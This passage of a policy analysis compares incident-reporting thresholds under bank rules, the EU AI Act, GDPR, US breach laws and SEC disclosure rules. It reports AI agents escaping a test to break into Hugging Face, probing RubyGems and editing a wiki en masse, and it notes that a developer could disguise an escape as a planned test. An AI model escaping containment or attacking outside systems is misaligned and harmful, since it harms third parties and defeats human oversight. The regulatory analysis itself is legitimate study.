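In one model, a bank chooses a strict or a lax reporting policy, and criminals learn which banks are lax. A lax bank reports a smaller share of its doubtful transactions but attracts more criminals, so it can file more reports than a strict one. A high count may therefore result from too many criminal customers rather than too much caution.

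The data fit this account. Banks filed more reports in US counties where they faced more competition, earned less or had less capital. To test whether profits were the cause, Gao and colleagues used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to some banks. Those banks' branches in other states then filed fewer reports, as the model predicts if banks with more money need risky customers less.

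Researchers have tested whether banks file reports to protect themselves from fines. If that were the main reason, they argue, the number of reports shouldn't predict later violations. They found that banks that filed more reports were more likely to be penalized later. This is evidence against defensive reporting as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. A bank that knows its controls are weak may file extra reports because it expects trouble.

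The disagreement matters for policy because lower fines would improve the reports of an honest bank that is afraid of making a mistake, but could encourage a lax bank to accept more criminals as customers. A regulator that sees only the number of reports can't easily tell the two apart.

### How AI developers differ from banks

Frontier AI developers would probably file far fewer reports than banks do. US financial institutions filed an average of 12,870 suspicious activity reports a day in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). At that rate, 80 reports, one for each of OpenAI's reported losses of control, would arrive in less than ten minutes. If ten developers each filed 100 incident reports a year and an official spent two hours on each, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

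The frontier AI laws also cover far fewer companies, only a handful of developers for now, while about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send Bank Secrecy Act reports to FinCEN. Bank reporting is concentrated too, as the top ten filers submitted about 45 percent of suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). But an official overseeing a few AI companies could call each one and ask how worried it was about an event. Takáts's result depends on the government being unable to do that.

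Regulators have also examined banks regularly for decades. Examiners study how a bank decides what to report, and they review some of its individual decisions, so they may notice what it left out. California has no comparable way to check on AI developers. Illinois's outside audits won't begin until 2028, and the auditors will have much less experience to draw on.

The penalties differ even more. FinCEN's $1.3 billion in penalties from three cases in one year is about 1,300 times the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's AI law. A bank also reports on its customers and is legally protected if it is wrong, while an AI developer reports on its own product. Both differences make defensive reporting less likely in California than among banks. Defensive reporting is a more realistic concern in the EU, where the maximum fines are much higher and the high-risk rules will apply to many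 more companies.

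## The EU AI Act's broad definition of a serious incident

Companies are most likely to report defensively when fines are high and they are unsure what counts as an incident, and the EU AI Act creates both conditions. Its definition of a serious incident is broad because harm to one person can be enough, the AI system can cause it indirectly, and a breach of fundamental-rights law counts even without injury or damage.

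In September 2025, the European Commission proposed how providers of high-risk systems should interpret this definition. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets some low thresholds. Serious harm to health can include any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. Damage to property is serious if the object no longer works for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. If an AI-controlled elevator door crushed a €300 phone, the damage would qualify as serious. The draft also lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, without explaining how to weigh them.

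The part of the definition that covers critical infrastructure is narrower, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers fix in six hours probably wouldn't qualify, but the loss of a substation that takes years to replace would. Providers have two days to report such a disruption. If they can't tell by then whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report. The Commission is deliberately accepting some over-reporting, since some of the disruptions will turn out to be reversible.

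### A wrong scan and a refused loan

One of the Commission's examples of indirect harm is an AI system that analyzes a medical image incorrectly, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. The system's error counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

Suppose the system misses a tumor, the doctor relies on it, and the patient's treatment starts months late. If doctors working alone would have missed the same tumor 30 percent of the time, there is a 70 percent chance that the error caused the delay. If they would have missed it 60 percent of the time, the chance is 40 percent. The draft describes the required likelihood as both "reasonably likely" and "more probable". A 40 percent chance might satisfy the first description but not the second.

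The provider doesn't have to report harm that comes from a user's unexpected mistake. If a doctor used software designed for adults on a small child, the provider would have to decide whether it should have foreseen this misuse.

Even clear harm to the patient might not have to be reported under Article 73. Software that diagnoses disease from scans is usually a medical device under EU law, and the AI Act limits Article 73 reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The provider would report the patient's injury under the medical device rules instead.

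In another of the Commission's examples, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the person is refused a loan. This isn't an injury or damage to property, so it could count only under the fundamental-rights part of the definition. A wrong score isn't necessarily discriminatory. It might breach EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, but a provider could dispute that too.

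Later in the draft, the Commission interprets the fundamental-rights part of the definition narrowly. It wants reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighborhoods.

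One refused loan is not large-scale interference, so the two passages are hard to reconcile. The Commission may have meant the loan example only to illustrate causation. But a lawyer can cite that example to justify reporting a single refusal, or the later passage to justify not reporting it.

The narrow interpretation matters because the fundamental-rights part of the definition is the only part that applies to many high-risk systems. Besides medical devices, these include AI in energy and water networks and credit scoring by banks, where other EU laws already require companies to report incidents. Authorities will still learn of a failed water pump through those laws. But if an AI system delays pipe repairs in neighborhoods where an ethnic minority lives, any report would have to come through Article 73, under the part of the definition that the Commission narrowed.

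### How many reports one system could produce

The difference between these interpretations can be very large for a widely used product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lenders use one credit-scoring system to assess a million loan applications a year. The system wrongly flags 1 percent of applicants, or 10,000 people, and lenders refuse 5,000 of them because of it. Of the people refused, 50 complain, and an authority confirms a legal breach in five of those cases.

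| What counts as a serious incident | Reports per year |
|---|---|
| Each wrongly refused applicant | 5,000 |
| Each legal breach that an authority has confirmed | 5 |
| Large-scale interference with fundamental rights, as in the draft | 1 if the errors mostly affect one ethnic group, for example; 0 if they are spread evenly |

If each applicant counted as a separate incident, the authorities would receive about 96 reports a week about one product. At two hours per report, just reading them would occupy five full-time officials. The AI Act gives an authority seven days after each notification to take appropriate measures.

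If only confirmed breaches counted as serious incidents, companies would file few reports, and those reports would be nearly useless. An authority that has confirmed a breach already knows about it, and the confirmation may come years after the system went wrong.

Counting individuals also causes problems in hiring. Suppose a recruitment system screens 200,000 women a year and rejects 53 percent of them, but only 50 percent of equally qualified men. It rejects 106,000 women, about 6,000 more than if it rejected them at the same rate as the men, but nobody can tell which 6,000. Any one rejected woman has about a 6 percent chance of being among them, so under a rule that counted individuals, the provider would have to report all 106,000 doubtful cases or none.

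The Commission's large-scale test avoids this, because the provider can report the whole pattern once. But the provider has to compare the rejection rates to find the pattern, and Article 73 doesn't clearly require that comparison. The Act's duty to investigate begins after the provider reports a serious incident. A provider that never checks for discrimination may therefore have nothing to report, much like a developer in California that doesn't look into an alert.

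A provider that does find the pattern may have to report it within two days instead of 15. The shorter deadline applies to a *widespread infringement*, which could include discrimination in at least three EU countries at once.

### Criticism of the definition and the draft

Businesses complained about the definition before the Commission published its draft. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that many of the definition's terms were undefined or vague. It reported broad criticism from industry that the resulting confusion made it hard to build compliance and reporting systems.

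The Commission is also worried about over-reporting. It defends its narrow reading of the fundamental-rights part of the definition by arguing that authorities could otherwise receive information about incidents that don't need their attention.

But the first purpose the Commission gives for Article 73 is early warning, which favors a broad definition. One patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may be bad luck, but if hospitals in four countries each report one such case, the authorities can see that the same software was involved and check it before a fifth hospital is affected. The Act helps them do this by requiring national authorities to pass every serious incident on to the Commission. A test that counts only large-scale interference can't provide early warning of discrimination, because the pattern must already be large when the first report arrives.

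Some people who responded to the consultation thought the draft was too narrow. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system fails once and causes one harm. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. No single provider's system malfunctioned, so it isn't clear who would report such an event. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between AI systems and harm that builds up over many occurrences.

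*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the EU's rules with California's by Gomez and colleagues. The comparison found that neither set of rules has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and that neither requires near misses to be reported.

It isn't known how the Commission will respond to the criticism. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. In late May 2026, the consultation page, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), still had only the draft, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version since. No provider has yet had to file a report under Article 73, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems,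 so claims that the article will produce too many or too few reports are still predictions.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The draft doesn't cover incidents that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic report involving their general-purpose models. Those fall under Article 55, which already applies. As mentioned earlier, Article 55 borrows a definition written for AI systems. This is a problem because a model, the trained core that a company builds systems around, can be dangerous before anyone has turned it into a product.

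The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap with a commitment on serious incidents that sets deadlines Article 55 lacks. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines, and the last column of this table compares them with California's law.

| Event | Deadline in the EU | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it also meets one of California's limbs |
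| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | Theft of weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result; cyberattacks, only if they meet one of the limbs |
| Death of a person | 10 days | If stolen weights or loss of control caused it, or if it was part of a catastrophe |
| Serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Injuries on the same conditions as deaths; property damage if a catastrophic risk causes over $1 billion; breaches of rights alone, no |

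A developer must also send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. If Article 73 allowed the same grouping, the 5,000 refused loans in the example could fit in one report.

The Act's four-part definition of a serious incident doesn't include the category for cybersecurity breaches. That category makes the theft of a model's weights reportable even if no one is hurt, as the first versions of the California and New York bills did.

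The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 55 binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, including those that release their models under an open license. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has to show that it complies with the Act in another way, and could argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also meets one of the four parts of the Act's definition of a serious incident.

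### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

In an article on EU incident reporting for the legal publication Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that similar incidents in the future may not be reportable.

The Code gives the simplest reason to report the breach, because OpenAI has signed it and OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on another company. The categories in the Act's own definition fit less well. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without any known permanent disruption. The breach might have infringed data protection law if the agents reached personal data, or counted as serious harm to property if the repairs were expensive enough, but a lawyer could dispute either claim.

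A bigger obstacle is that the attack came out of a test, and the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data. This test may not meet that definition, because OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to get out. One of the two models was unreleased, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the EU's rules may not cover it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already on the market, which makes it harder to argue that the whole event fell outside the Act.

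EU officials interpret the Act more broadly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reported. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official answered the lawyers' objection by arguing that the Act can cover an escape from a test if the escape affects the EU market. No court has settled the question.

Suppose the next escape involves only an unreleased model, which breaks into a company with no customers in Europe. Even if the attack were as dangerous as the one on Hugging Face, the developer could argue that the research exclusion applies and that the escape didn't affect the EU market. If it hadn't signed the Code, it could also dispute that a cyberattack is a serious incident at all.

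### OpenAI's notification and the contrast with California

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Eight days later, Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

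The same breach therefore led to a notification in the EU, while a California official testified that it didn't meet the state's threshold. The reporting model would predict this difference from the two definitions. The chance that an authority would count the breach as reportable was close to zero under California's definition, but high enough under the EU's that a cautious lawyer would recommend a report.

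But OpenAI may have had other reasons to notify the Commission. It was about to announce its role publicly, so notifying the Commission privately a little earlier revealed almost nothing that wouldn't soon be in the news. The notification may also have earned some goodwill less than two weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine. OpenAI had also been in contact with US authorities, although California's law didn't require a report. One event isn't enough to separate the effect of the definition from the effects of the fines, the publicity and the company's relationship with the regulator.

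Two of OpenAI's other incidents are a better test because the company had not already decided to make them public. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw. Independent researchers linked the agents to OpenAI, which replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report by September 18, a week after the researchers published their account.

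Euractiv also reports that OpenAI didn't notify the AI Office about the German website, and suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The website was a wiki for software developers, where researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. Its owners could presumably reverse most of those edits, so OpenAI can argue that the harm wasn't serious.

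Another news article, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), seems to contradict this. On September 7, Regnier confirmed that the Commission was examining an incident report from OpenAI, and the article presented it as a report about the wiki. But Regnier's quoted remark doesn't name the incident, and he declined to give the report's date. He may have meant the report about Hugging Face. On September 8, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's blog, questioned whether the AI Act had required OpenAI to file a report at all.

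If Euractiv is right, OpenAI's behavior doesn't look like defensive reporting. In the earlier example, a company that expected the maximum EU fine would report any event with more than a 0.8 percent chance of being reportable, and both of these incidents surely had a higher chance than that. OpenAI may expect a far smaller fine. It may also have thought that not reporting these incidents carried little risk, because both began before August 2, when the Commission's power to fine took effect. Two decisions by one company in the first weeks of enforcement can't show whether the EU will receive too few reports in the long run.

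In late August, the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests. Among other things, the Commission is asking providers whether they run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

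## What data breach laws show about thresholds

Companies have had to disclose data breaches for over twenty years, under rules with very different thresholds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notification unless a breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US state laws require notice when an outsider gets hold of personal data, although many exempt a company that finds little chance of harm. A US securities rule requires disclosure only of cyber incidents that matter to investors.

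Suppose a hacker copies the names and driver's license numbers of 2,000 customers of a publicly traded retailer. The police arrest him the next day and find no sign that he passed on the data.

| Rule | Trigger | Would the retailer have to give notice? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people | Probably, to the data protection authority |
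| California | An unauthorized person acquired unencrypted personal data, or the company reasonably believes so | Yes, to the customers and the state attorney general |
| Florida | Unauthorized access, but a company need not tell the people affected if it finds that financial harm is unlikely | Yes, to the state; perhaps not to the customers |
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | The company determines that the incident is material to investors | Almost certainly not |

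### The first months of the GDPR

Under the GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, a company must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. Failing to do so can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches include accidental disclosure and loss of data, so a clinic that emails a test result to the wrong patient may have to report it.

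The UK was still an EU member in 2018, so the new duty to report breaches applied there. In the year before it took effect, UK organizations voluntarily reported 3,156 breaches, up from 2,447 a year earlier, according to ITPro's *People are more aware of their data rights than ever before*. Monthly notifications then rose from under 400 in April 2018 to over 1,700 in June, according to *GDPR* (2019), a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The actual number of breaches can't plausibly have quadrupled in two months, so the new law must explain most of the increase. But the duty to report, much higher fines and heavy publicity all arrived at once, and the totals can't show how much each contributed.

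The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, soon found that it was getting reports it didn't need. At a webinar that summer, ICO staff described companies so worried about breaking the rules that they reported breaches below the threshold, according to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service. In September, ICO deputy commissioner James Dipple-Johnstone told a business audience that the breach reporting line was receiving about 500 calls a week (*CBI Cyber Security*, 2018). Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach didn't meet the threshold.

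Dipple-Johnstone gave three reasons for over-reporting. Some companies wanted to be transparent, some wanted to manage what they saw as a risk to themselves, and some thought they had to report everything. Only the second is defensive reporting. A company that misunderstands the rule needs a clearer explanation, not a lower fine. The ICO hadn't yet fined anyone under the new law, so companies that reported out of fear were reacting to penalties they expected.

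In the first nine months, the ICO received 11,562 notifications and closed 7,771 cases with no further action. Stuart Davey, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said companies were notifying "on a precautionary basis" because of the short deadline, the lack of detailed guidance and the threat of large fines. Some of the reports in the closed cases were still useful, because an authority may close a case when the company has already fixed the problem, and it needs the report to find that out.

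The rule produced needless reports, and many organizations also missed its 72-hour deadline. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) cites ICO data showing that 7,340 of 21,705 notifications arrived late.

### One definition, very different counts

Authorities across Europe received an average of 443 data breach notifications a day in the year to January 27, 2026, up 22 percent from 363 the year before, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Earlier editions put the average at 278 a day in the year to January 2020 and 331 a year later. The survey covers the UK, which kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

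| Country | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Total since May 2018 | Per 100,000 people, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 33,471 | 39,773 | 210,913 | 223.79 |
| Denmark | 7,165 | 9,982 | 63,784 | 167.12 |
| Ireland | 5,730 | 5,906 | 48,240 | 112.86 |
| Poland | 14,286 | 19,065 | 89,269 | 49.27 |
| Germany | 27,829 | 34,467 | 201,921 | 40.97 |
| UK | 9,918 | 10,603 | 78,810 | 15.49 |
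| France | 4,377 | 9,335 | 33,664 | 13.65 |
| Spain | 2,989 | 3,033 | 14,744 | 6.42 |
| Italy | 2,400 | 2,465 | 13,561 | 4.04 |

Relative to population, Dutch organizations sent about 55 times as many notifications as Italian ones. At the Dutch rate, the Italian authority would have received over 136,000 notifications instead of 2,465. Several authorities, including the Dutch and Italian ones, hadn't published full figures for the year, so DLA Piper estimated part of the data. But the gap is almost the same in the totals since 2018.

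Both countries apply the same definition and the same maximum fine, so neither can explain this difference. Actual fines are also too similar to explain it. The Dutch authority has imposed about €350 million under the GDPR and the Italian one about €277 million, although few of these fines were for missed notifications. Dutch organizations are also unlikely to lose personal data 55 times as often as Italian ones.

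The remaining explanation is that organizations and authorities apply the rule differently. The Netherlands introduced its own reporting duty in 2016, so Dutch companies had more than two years of practice before the GDPR. They may also have learned that reporting a small breach rarely causes trouble. California, New York and Illinois define AI incidents in nearly identical terms but have companies send reports to different offices, so the number of reports could likewise vary widely between them.

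The counts have also moved in opposite directions over time. UK organizations sent an average of 1,276 notifications a month in the first nine months of the GDPR and about 884 a month in the latest year. Over the same period, the French average rose from 307 to about 778. The UK decline fits the ICO's early promise to discourage needless reports. Companies may also have become less careful about reporting after the initial publicity faded, and the totals alone can't show which explanation is right.

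DLA Piper can't say what caused the 22 percent rise in breach notifications across Europe in the latest year. It suggests more cyberattacks, more media attention and new EU laws with their own reporting duties as possible causes. The GDPR's wording on when a breach must be reported hadn't changed, so it can't have caused the rise.

### The proposal to raise the threshold

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a higher threshold for reporting breaches as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A company currently has to notify the authority "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" to people. Under the proposal, it would have to do so only if the breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The deadline would also rise from 72 to 96 hours.

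The proposal changes whether a company has to report a breach when it is unsure of the risk. Suppose an employer emails a worker's payslip to a former colleague, who doesn't reply when asked to delete it. The employer can't tell whether this will cause harm. Under the current rule, it should report the breach, because it can't conclude that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposed rule, it doesn't have to, because it has no evidence that a high risk is likely.

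The Commission wants authorities to focus on higher-risk incidents and companies to be able to comply more easily, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's statement that the package isn't meant to weaken protection. Under the proposal, all companies would use a common template, and data protection authorities would draw up examples of high-risk breaches.

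The authorities that would stop receiving most of these reports support the change. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* gives the view of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and of the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor. Both say the higher threshold and longer deadline would greatly reduce the administrative burden without affecting the protection of people's data. DLA Piper says the authorities have been "inundated" and want to focus on serious incidents. This is evidence that low-value reports do real harm, as in the dilution problem with bank reports.

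However, the GDPR already requires companies to tell the people affected when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, with a few exceptions. If the same threshold applied to reports to authorities, they would mostly learn of breaches that companies already had to disclose to the victims. They would also lose reports of smaller breaches, which can reveal a shared fault, like the wrong diagnoses in the AI Act example. Companies must keep internal records of breaches they don't report, but an authority has to know which company to ask for them.

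Some privacy advocates have attacked the whole Omnibus, and DLA Piper quotes the phrase "death by a thousand cuts". Hickman (2026), a lawyer at White & Case, expects the extra 24 hours to make very little difference to most companies, because a first report has to be brief anyway and the details follow later. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, points out that a company hit by a cyberattack may still have only 24 hours to report it under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

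The proposal isn't law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council's text keeps both the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline. The Commission wanted a single EU portal for incident reports, but the Council prefers one entry point in each country, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

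Talks between the two institutions can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it hadn't done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In March, EU leaders wanted agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. They now aim for the end of 2027, Lewis Silkin writes.

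If the change passes, it will be a better test of thresholds than the arrival of the GDPR was, because the maximum fines would stay the same and the UK, which isn't bound by the Omnibus, would offer a comparison. If notifications fell by 70 percent in the EU and stayed flat in the UK, the new rules would be the most likely reason. But the test wouldn't completely isolate the threshold's effect, because the deadline, the template and the entry points would change too.

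### Taking data and causing harm

California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. These laws mainly require companies to notify the people whose data leaked. Many also require notice to a state authority, often only when the breach affects at least a certain number of residents.

In California, a company must disclose a breach if an unauthorized person acquired the data, or if the company reasonably believes so. The company doesn't have to predict what the person will do with the data, but proving acquisition can still be difficult. If a hacker spent a week on a server and the company kept no logs of what left it, the company may argue that it has no reason to believe anyone copied the data. Poor record-keeping can reduce what a company has to disclose.

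Other states add a test of harm but differ in how they handle uncertainty. Florida excuses a company from telling the people affected if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably determines that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. Ohio includes risk in its definition of a breach, so an event counts only if it causes a material risk of identity theft or fraud, or if the company reasonably believes that it has done so or will.

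Suppose 100 companies each find that a hacker has taken customer data. After investigating, 10 conclude that misuse of the data is likely, 30 conclude that it is unlikely, and 60 cannot tell.

| Rule | Companies that notify their customers |
|---|---|
| Notify whenever someone has taken the data | 100 |
| Notify unless an investigation shows that harm is unlikely | 70 |
| Notify only if the evidence shows a material risk of harm | 10 |

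The last two rules both depend on harm, but they produce very different numbers because a rule like Florida's requires notice in the 60 uncertain cases and one like Ohio's doesn't. They also give companies different reasons to investigate, since a thorough investigation can remove the duty to send notices under Florida's rule but can mainly create that duty under Ohio's. The real gap would be smaller if a court found that some of the uncertain cases gave a company a reasonable belief in a material risk, which it might.

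Florida also makes the exception harder to abuse. A company that decides not to notify people must put its reasons in writing, keep them for five years and send them to the state within 30 days. An official can then challenge those reasons, even if customers never hear about the breach.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of these laws, estimated that adopting one reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. It used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, which allowed a comparison of changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet. The result is evidence that disclosure laws have some effect on crime, but it doesn't settle which trigger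 works better or show how many notices a harm exception removes.

Comparing the number of notices across states wouldn't easily show this either. A national retailer that has to notify its customers in California will often notify those in Ohio at the same time, because the news will reach them anyway. The exception should matter most for local companies, whose breaches are also the least likely to make the news.

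### Cyber incidents that investors care about

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule with a much higher threshold. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is *material*. It does so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events between quarterly reports. In US securities law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

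The deadline starts when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A company could gain time by postponing that decision, so the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay.

The rule took effect for most companies in December 2023, and several early filers used Item 1.05 for incidents that they did not call material, despite the high threshold. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to Russia had read the emails of some of its senior leaders. It wrote that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations and that it hadn't yet determined whether a material financial impact was likely. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar notice about the same group of hackers a few days later.

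This looks like defensive reporting, because staying silent could have led to an SEC investigation or a shareholder lawsuit. The chance of discovery had also become harder to predict. In November 2023, the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack on it. The rule wasn't yet in force, but the complaint showed that attackers might report companies that didn't disclose.

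On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies not to use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they hadn't yet decided. He suggested another item, such as Item 8.01 for other events. He explained that if companies reported all of these incidents under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, or the reverse. Companies that later found an incident to be material would still have to file under Item 1.05 within four business days. He added that he didn't want to discourage voluntary disclosure.

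Companies began to follow this advice. Ten days later, Live Nation disclosed a breach at its subsidiary Ticketmaster under Item 8.01 and said it did not expect a material impact. But in July 2024, AT&T still used Item 1.05 to disclose the theft of call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, even though it said it didn't believe the incident was likely to be material to its finances.

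The change is informative because Gerding told companies where to report doubtful cases without altering the definition of materiality or the penalties. Investors could still read about these cases, but an Item 1.05 filing became a better sign that a company thought an incident was serious. Counting only Item 1.05 filings before and after May 2024 would therefore wrongly suggest that companies had become more secretive.

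### Attacks that companies withheld

Filings can't show which incidents companies withheld. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) looked for evidence of withheld incidents in the stock market. They compared attacks that US listed companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld but outsiders later discovered. The study predates Item 1.05, but companies already had a general duty to disclose material information.

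When outsiders discovered an attack that a company had withheld, its share price fell by about 3.6 percent that month, compared with only about 0.7 percent after a disclosed attack. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which are the ones a materiality rule is meant to make companies disclose.

They also used the two price reactions to estimate when managers stop withholding news of an attack. In their model, managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. The legal duty to disclose depends on how important the attack is, not on how much investors suspect.

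The difference in share prices has other possible explanations. Investors may punish a company for hiding an attack as well as for the attack itself, in which case the withheld attacks needn't have been more severe. The sample also includes only the withheld attacks that somebody discovered. A large theft of customer data is more likely to be discovered than a small one, so the undiscovered attacks may have been milder on average. The study can't count those attacks, so the 40 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions about what managers want and what investors can infer.

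Still, the market's reaction may matter more than a fine. Suppose a $10 billion company would lose $70 million in market value by disclosing an attack, and $360 million if someone else revealed it. Ignoring fines, it would expect to lose less by staying silent if the chance of discovery was below about 19 percent. A $1 million fine would barely change that threshold. This comparison assumes that the same attack could cause either loss, depending on who revealed it, which the study can't establish.

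### How Uber reclassified a breach

In the fall of 2016, two hackers copied data about some 57 million Uber users and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. State laws such as California's clearly cover names and driver's license numbers that an unauthorized person has acquired, so the definition was not the problem.

Uber had more reason than most companies to keep quiet, because the FTC was already investigating its security after a breach in 2014. According to the US Department of Justice, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the FTC under oath ten days before he learned of the new breach. Reporting it would have given the FTC more evidence against the company.

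Instead, Uber treated the hackers as researchers. Like many technology companies, it had a *bug bounty* program, which rewards people who find security flaws and report them responsibly. In December 2016, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through the program, which normally paid at most $10,000. Sullivan also had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. After Uber's staff identified the hackers, the hackers signed new copies under their real names, with the same false statement.

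Uber's paperwork contradicted the elements that made the event reportable, which were unauthorized access and the acquisition of data. Uber recorded the hackers as invited researchers, whose access would have been authorized, and wrote that they had taken nothing. A clearer definition wouldn't have helped, because Uber went beyond reading the definition narrowly and recorded facts it knew were false. An AI developer could do something similar by recording an agent's unexpected escape as a planned part of a test.

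Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed the breach in November 2017. The Justice Department says Sullivan had earlier removed the details about the stolen data from a summary for him. In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Neither charge was for breaking a breach notification law. A judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and rejected the argument that Uber could authorize the hackers' access after the fact.

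Uber's year of silence also harmed others. The Justice Department says that after the cover-up, the same hackers broke into the online learning site Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data too.

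## What medical and vehicle reporting shows about missed and excess reports

Most missing reports in medicine have more ordinary causes than Uber's concealment of a breach it knew about. A nurse may not connect a patient's rash with a new drug, may consider it a normal side effect, or may mean to fill in the form and never do it. A broader legal definition wouldn't help when the nurse doesn't make the connection or doesn't get around to the form.

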